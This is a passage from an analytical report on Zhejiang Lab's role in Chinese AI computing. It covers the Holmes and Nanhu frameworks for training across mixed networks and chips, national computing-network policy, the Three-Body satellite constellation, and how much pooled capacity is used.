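Combining clusters can also be a poor use of them. On the smallest workload, 32 InfiniBand GPUs processed 99 examples a second. Adding 32 RoCE GPUs raised this to 112, a 13% gain from twice as many GPUs. On the largest workload the gain was 52%. Some of the shortfall from a full doubling comes from splitting a fixed number of examples among more GPUs, since doubling the InfiniBand GPUs raised the rate by only 50% and 68% respectively on the same workloads. Still, a lab with two such models to train would do better to train one on each cluster. Joining the clusters makes sense when one model is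 urgent or too large for either cluster alone.

Yang and colleagues also compared Holmes with three existing frameworks by training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs with mixed networks. The full version of Holmes reached 183 TFLOPS per GPU, against 132 for Megatron-LM, and also beat Megatron-DeepSpeed and Megatron-LLaMA. Megatron-LM's speed matched the Ethernet result for that workload, as expected if it had fallen back to Ethernet.

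Most of the improvement came from the arrangement of the groups and the choice of network cards, which reached 168 TFLOPS on their own. Nearly all the rest came from an optimizer, adapted from Megatron-LM and Megatron-LLaMA, that exchanges data while the GPUs are still calculating. The uneven division of layers added only 2 to 4 TFLOPS, because every GPU was an A100 and there was little difference in speed to correct. It could matter much more with different chips. If one chip were half as fast as the other, an even division would leave the faster one idle about half the time.

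### Limits of the Holmes experiments

Yang and colleagues trained their models only partially, to measure speed. They assumed that connections were stable and every device stayed online, and left fault handling to later work. This is a serious gap, because a training run can last months and one failed machine can stop all the others.

The detailed results cover at most 64 GPUs. In a separate test with a 39.1-billion-parameter model, Holmes gained more from additional nodes than the other frameworks did. The authors expect it to scale to hundreds of nodes. Some runs must have used settings other than those listed, because the 7.5-billion-parameter model is listed with three pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism, and neither 32 nor 64 GPUs can be divided evenly into three stages.

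The experiments varied the networks but used only Nvidia chips, which is their most important limitation for Zhejiang Lab. They did not test whether an A100 could train a model together with an Ascend or Enflame chip. Such a run would face the same software and rounding problems as moving a model to a domestic chip.

### Mixing chips from different makers

The lab's later Nanhu Computing Framework is meant to combine different kinds of chips. A list of award winners in China Daily (2025) credits the framework to Zhejiang Lab, so the 97% availability that the World Internet Conference reported for a 10,000-GPU cluster refers to the lab's software. The cluster could be the one that the lab's staff helped to build, but no known source connects the two.

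Nanhu can use several brands of accelerator in one training run. Like Holmes, it can divide a model's layers unevenly. It uses ordinary processors to search for a good way to split up the work, so that expensive accelerators aren't tied up in trial runs. The conference reports this cuts the cost of tuning by over 90%. A communication library written for Nanhu lets accelerators of different brands exchange data directly by RDMA, whereas Holmes used Ethernet between unlike clusters. Nanhu also handles the faults that Holmes didn't address. It detects them within seconds, and training jobs reportedly spent 98.1% of their time on useful work.

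These figures need some caution because the conference does not name the brands, give the size of the mixed runs, or fully explain the comparison behind the improvement of over 30% in training efficiency that it reports. The lab also helped to found the conference, which gave Nanhu an award in November 2025.

Other projects, not known to involve the lab, make the general approach more credible. *HETHUB* (2024) describes training Llama 2 models on up to 768 accelerators, with one AMD chip for every five of an unnamed second type. It divides the work much as Holmes does, using pipelines between unlike nodes and tensor parallelism inside each node. *HetCCL* (2026) describes a communication library that was tested on chips from four makers and made training up to 16.9% faster. The library reached over 97% of the normal single-brand speed when collecting data from all the chips, but only a little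 over 70% when also adding the data up, as data parallelism requires. This is a good reason to keep the exchange of gradients among chips of the same kind, even when unlike chips can connect directly.

### Training over long distances

Yang and colleagues suggest using Holmes for clusters in different places, but they don't report the distance or delay between their test clusters. Distance alone might not be a great obstacle, since a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber, less than the 16 milliseconds needed to send the block of activations in the illustration. But a shared long-distance line may have much less spare bandwidth, and a brief interruption could hold up every chip in the run.

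Zhejiang Lab is not known to have done any long-distance training, but other Chinese groups are working on it. Purple Mountain Laboratories (2025), in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, call it a frontier research direction and argue that future models may need more chips than one site can easily house or power. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a test of pipeline parallelism on 64 Ascend chips in three data centers, linked by an optical network designed not to lose data. This test was closer to real long-distance training than the Holmes tests were, but it used only one make of chip.

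### Whether the lab has finished a model this way

There is no evidence that the lab used Holmes to train a finished model. The conference does state that developers have used Nanhu to train models with a trillion parameters, and the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网) repeats this in *17项领先科技,透视全球发展“智能引擎”* (2025). Neither source names the models or their owners. The lab's own 021 is too small to be one of them. The models may belong to other organizations, or the runs may have been tests that stopped early, as the Holmes runs did. A training report for 021 that listed its chips and software would show whether the lab relies on mixed clusters for its own models.

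## What part does the lab play in provincial and national computing networks?

Zhejiang Lab builds clusters and writes software for linking them, but no known document shows it operating a public computing network on the ground. Its clearest contribution to ground-based networks is a 10,000-card cluster at a provincial center that a separate company probably runs. The lab plays a larger role in orbit, where it leads a constellation of computing satellites that other organizations build.

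### What the national plans ask for

Much of China's demand for computing comes from the east coast, while land and renewable electricity are cheaper inland. The "East Data, West Computing" program, which began in 2022, concentrates data centers in eight hub regions and improves the networks between them. One inland cluster, in Qingyang, Gansu province, had more than 50 EFLOPS of AI capacity by August 2025 and mainly served customers in the large eastern regions, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025).

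In December 2023 the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies issued "opinions", a type of policy instruction, on expanding the program into a national integrated computing network, which would schedule ordinary, AI and supercomputing capacity as one system. The opinions called for the hubs to host at least 60% of new capacity by the end of 2025, and for data to travel between them in about 20 milliseconds. CAICT reported in November 2025 that the 20-millisecond goal had largely been met. That is fast enough for many uses of trained models, since CAICT puts the acceptable delay for a text chatbot at about 50 milliseconds.

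The centers still belonged to many owners and used different chips and interfaces. The industry ministry's 2025 action plan on interconnection, *算力互联互通行动计划*, addresses this. It sets a 2026 target for common standards and identifiers, working national, regional and industry platforms, and links to the public capacity of the country's leading computing companies. By 2028, standard connections should cover most public capacity nationwide, so that users can find and use it on demand.

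The action plan also calls for training models with up to ten trillion parameters across mixed clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 cards. Zhejiang Lab's Holmes and Nanhu software address the same problem, but the plan does not mention the lab.

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reached 2,185 EFLOPS* (August 2026). TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports a 177% increase over the previous year. Reaching the ministry's 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS would require growth of only about 40% a year. The lab's 2023 equipment, at about 0.5 EFLOPS, would be less than one four-thousandth of the 2026 national total.

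### The path of one job

An undated plan for the interconnection system, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, describes one national node, which already exists, with regional and industry nodes below it. Local companies or public institutions run the regional nodes. Suppose a hospital wants 64 accelerators for ten days to adapt a medical model:

1. A data center with spare accelerators has already registered at its regional node. The node gave its capacity a unique identifier, which records the owner, industry, location, type and specifications, and filed it with the national node.
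2. The regional node connects to the data center through a standard interface, so it can see what the center offers.
3. The hospital submits its request. The node searches for suitable accelerators and for a network route to them.
4. The hospital's data travels to the center, over a dedicated line if a telecom company has opened one.
5. The job runs, and the node reports on it to the national node. The action plan encourages sellers to charge by the card-hour, and this job would use 15,360 of them.

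Card-hours suit small jobs like this one. CAICT found that computing centers usually price fine-tuning and running models by the card-hour, but rent out whole servers by the month for the first stage of training.

Moving the data can be the slowest part. China's newest backbone lines carry 400 Gbps per channel. Even with a whole channel to itself, a month of FAST's data would take about 17 hours to arrive.

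### The lab's documented roles

The lab's staff led the construction of the 10,000-card cluster at the Zhejiang New-type Computing Center. In June 2026 Zhejiang Daily's *浙江聚力打造人工智能创新发展高地* reported that the center had a 13,000 PFLOPS (13 EFLOPS) cluster in use. At face value, that is about 26 times the capacity of the lab's 2023 inventory. It is also well above the 3 to 7 EFLOPS estimated for 10,000 cards from comparisons with other clusters.

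The center may have expanded since the lab's team finished the first cluster. Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD delivers about 300 PFLOPS with 384 Ascend cards, so reaching 13 EFLOPS at that speed would take roughly 16,600 cards. The 13 EFLOPS figure may also be a sparse or low-precision rating. The newspaper doesn't name the chips or the type of arithmetic.

The article quotes a deputy general manager of Zhejiang Computing Power Technology, who said the cluster could train two of the latest DeepSeek models at once. His company therefore probably runs the center, though the article doesn't say so directly. The company built and runs Hangzhou's scheduling platform, which sells capacity from many owners to customers who often need less than 10 PFLOPS. By June 2026 the platform had served nearly 100 small and medium-sized companies and handled more than 200 million yuan in sales. No evidence has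 been found that Zhejiang Lab supplies any of the platform's capacity.

The same article describes the lab's 021 as a trillion-parameter model, but five months later Jiang said it had 236 billion parameters. There may be a larger version, in which case 021 could be one of the trillion-parameter models that developers reportedly trained with Nanhu.

The lab supplies computing directly to research partners. Since March 2024 it has run 35 "seed classes", in which young researchers spend 45 days to six months training a particular model. The lab provides teachers, data and computing power. More than 30 partner organizations have taken part. A class with the genomics institute BGI-Research produced Genos, a human genome model with more than ten billion parameters. Jiang does not report how much computing the classes used.

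| Network or project | Zhejiang Lab's documented role | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang New-type Computing Center | Led construction of the first 10,000-card cluster | Probably Zhejiang Computing Power Technology |
| Hangzhou scheduling platform | None found | Zhejiang Computing Power Technology |
| China Computing Net | Unclear | Led by Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen |
| Alkaid and Nanhu | Software developer | No known use in a public network |
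| Seed classes | Research partner and supplier of capacity | Zhejiang Lab, with partners |
| Haina data hub, with over 60 PB of open data | Supplier of data | Zhejiang Lab |
| Three-Body Computing Constellation | Initiator and developer of key technology | Zhejiang Lab has the control room; partners build the satellites |

The Hangzhou AI computing center, which CAICT credits with serving more than 500 local companies and schools, is a separate facility and not part of the lab's capacity.

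### The Three-Body Computing Constellation

The lab announced its constellation in November 2024 and named it after the three-body problem, that of predicting how three bodies move under each other's gravity. A rocket carried the first 12 satellites into orbit on May 14, 2025. The lab neither makes nor owns satellites, according to Dai Kailin's *把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (2026), a Zhejiang Online report. According to Jiang, 26 companies took part in the first launch, including the satellite maker ADA Space.

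The fastest of these satellites can perform 744 trillion operations a second. *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026), a China Daily article, gives a combined figure of 5,000 trillion for all 12. It calls these floating-point operations, but the unit in the Chinese reports, TOPS, usually refers to 8-bit integer operations. Eight A100s, which fit in one ordinary server, have the same combined rating as the 12 satellites in dense 8-bit arithmetic. If the figure were for dense FP16, it would match the rating of 16 A100s.

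According to Dai, the full constellation is planned to have 1,000 satellites and a total capacity of one quintillion operations a second. EHangzhou's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026) gives 100 quintillion. This is probably a translation error, because the Chinese phrase for one quintillion begins with the word for "hundred". The higher figure would require satellites more than 130 times as fast as the best of the first group. If both ratings are taken at face value, a finished constellation with a capacity of one quintillion would have less than a tenth of the capacity already in use at the provincial center.

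The satellites use lasers and microwaves to exchange data. In February 2026, after nearly nine months of testing, the team reported links among six of them, half of the first group. This falls short of Jiang's description of the launch, which implies that a whole orbit of satellites was connected. No later count of working links has been found.

The constellation has carried out several real tasks:

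- In November 2025 a model with 8 billion parameters surveyed 189 square kilometers of northwestern China and identified stadiums and bridges under heavy snow.
- On November 12, 2025 the constellation detected a fire in the northwest while taking routine pictures, according to China Youth Daily's *三体计算星座* (2026). The model judged that it was probably burning straw.
- On February 6, 2026 three satellites worked together to find bodies of water that had frozen over.
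- Two satellites with X-ray detectors sorted gamma-ray bursts, which are brief flashes from distant explosions, with a reported accuracy of 99%.

All four results come from the lab through state media. The reports don't give the number of bursts behind the 99% figure or the rate of false fire alarms, so they are better evidence that the models ran in orbit than of how well they worked.

Two more satellites followed on July 24, 2026. One carries a GPU from MetaX, a Chinese chip designer, and uses a model from the lab to manage its operations. If clouds spoil a picture, the model can cancel the task and plan another attempt. An executive at one of the companies that built the satellite said the chip's reliability in orbit had already been confirmed, but Zhejiang Online published his remark in *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (2026) less than twelve hours after launch. The other satellite runs weather models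 and sends down finished forecasts.

By November 2026 the constellation had 17 satellites and had tested 28 models. The lab plans to have about 100 satellites by 2027 and 1,000 by around 2032. To reach 100 by the end of 2027, it would have to add more than six a month, but it added only five in total in the 18 months after the first launch. ADA Space finished five more satellites in November, according to IT之家's *国星宇航“星算”计划 03 组卫星下线、近期择机发射，目标 2800 颗算力卫星组网* (2026), but they are part of its own plan for 2,800 satellites and don't count toward the lab's total.

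### Why computing in orbit is different

The main reason to compute in orbit is to send less data to the ground. Li Chao, the project's chief engineer, told China Daily that one remote-sensing satellite can produce about 0.1 PB a day. Sending all of it down would take a constant 9 Gbps, but a satellite is within reach of a given ground station only for short periods. Li said that less than 10% of most satellites' data can be used effectively.

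A satellite running a trained model can send the model's results instead of the raw data. For the gamma-ray bursts, this cut transmissions from several hundred megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes, and processing time from hours to seconds. Each satellite can do much of this work alone, so a slow or broken link causes limited disruption.

Training a large model takes far more computing than running one, and the chips must communicate constantly. At their full rated speed, the first 12 satellites would need three and a half years to train LLaMA-65B, even if exchanging data took no time. The constellation is therefore useful for running models near the source of the data, but it adds almost nothing to China's capacity for training them.

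### Will the pooled capacity be used?

Critics of ground-based computing networks can point out that connecting data centers doesn't make them suitable for the same job. CAICT found in 2025 that use of China's AI computing centers varied widely, and that local centers led by governments or state-owned investors especially needed to deliver more value. It also found that centers tended to put construction ahead of operation. CAICT gives no national utilization rate, and some public centers are busy. The one in Ningbo, also in Zhejiang, reports that it has used more than 80% of its capacity since opening in 2023.

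A network's total capacity can be misleading when it is split among many small centers. The platform in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, pools 3,555 PFLOPS from 20 centers, an average of 178 PFLOPS each. That is slightly less than the dense rating of Zhejiang Lab's 608 A100s. A center of that size could fine-tune a moderate-sized model but is far smaller than a 10,000-card cluster. Training a large model across several centers would require sending data over long distances at every step, perhaps between different types of chips.

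The Wuxi platform had served 17 companies and arranged deals worth 24 million yuan when CAICT described it. At the price the Southern University of Science and Technology paid for A100s in 2024, that sum would rent the whole pool for ten days to three weeks, depending on whether the pool's rating is dense or sparse. This suggests that the platform had sold only a small part of what it could offer, though the centers may have had other customers and so weren't necessarily idle.

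The planners reply that better scheduling will bring in more customers. CAICT argues that platforms can send jobs from a crowded region to idle centers elsewhere, and that 90% of training work is fine-tuning, which smaller centers can handle. People's Posts and Telecommunications News reported that China Telecom's platform, which connects more than 350 pools of computing resources, had raised utilization above 75%. The newspaper did not explain how the company measured utilization.

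Telecom operators have also tested training over long distances. China Unicom trained a model across 300 kilometers at more than 95% of the effective speed of a single cluster, and China Mobile and its partners reported over 98% for a 70-billion-parameter model spread across several centers. These results are much better than most of Holmes's mixed-network results and weaken the argument that distance rules out joint training. But CAICT does not report how many chips were used or whether they came from different makers, and a prepared test on an operator's own network is easier than a months-long run across centers with different owners.

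Pooling therefore seems most useful for running trained models, fine-tuning, and scientific searches that are easy to split up. The industry ministry isn't relying on pooling for the largest models. Its plan for 2030 includes more single clusters of at least 10,000 cards, some with 100,000 or more. China already had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators by mid-2026.
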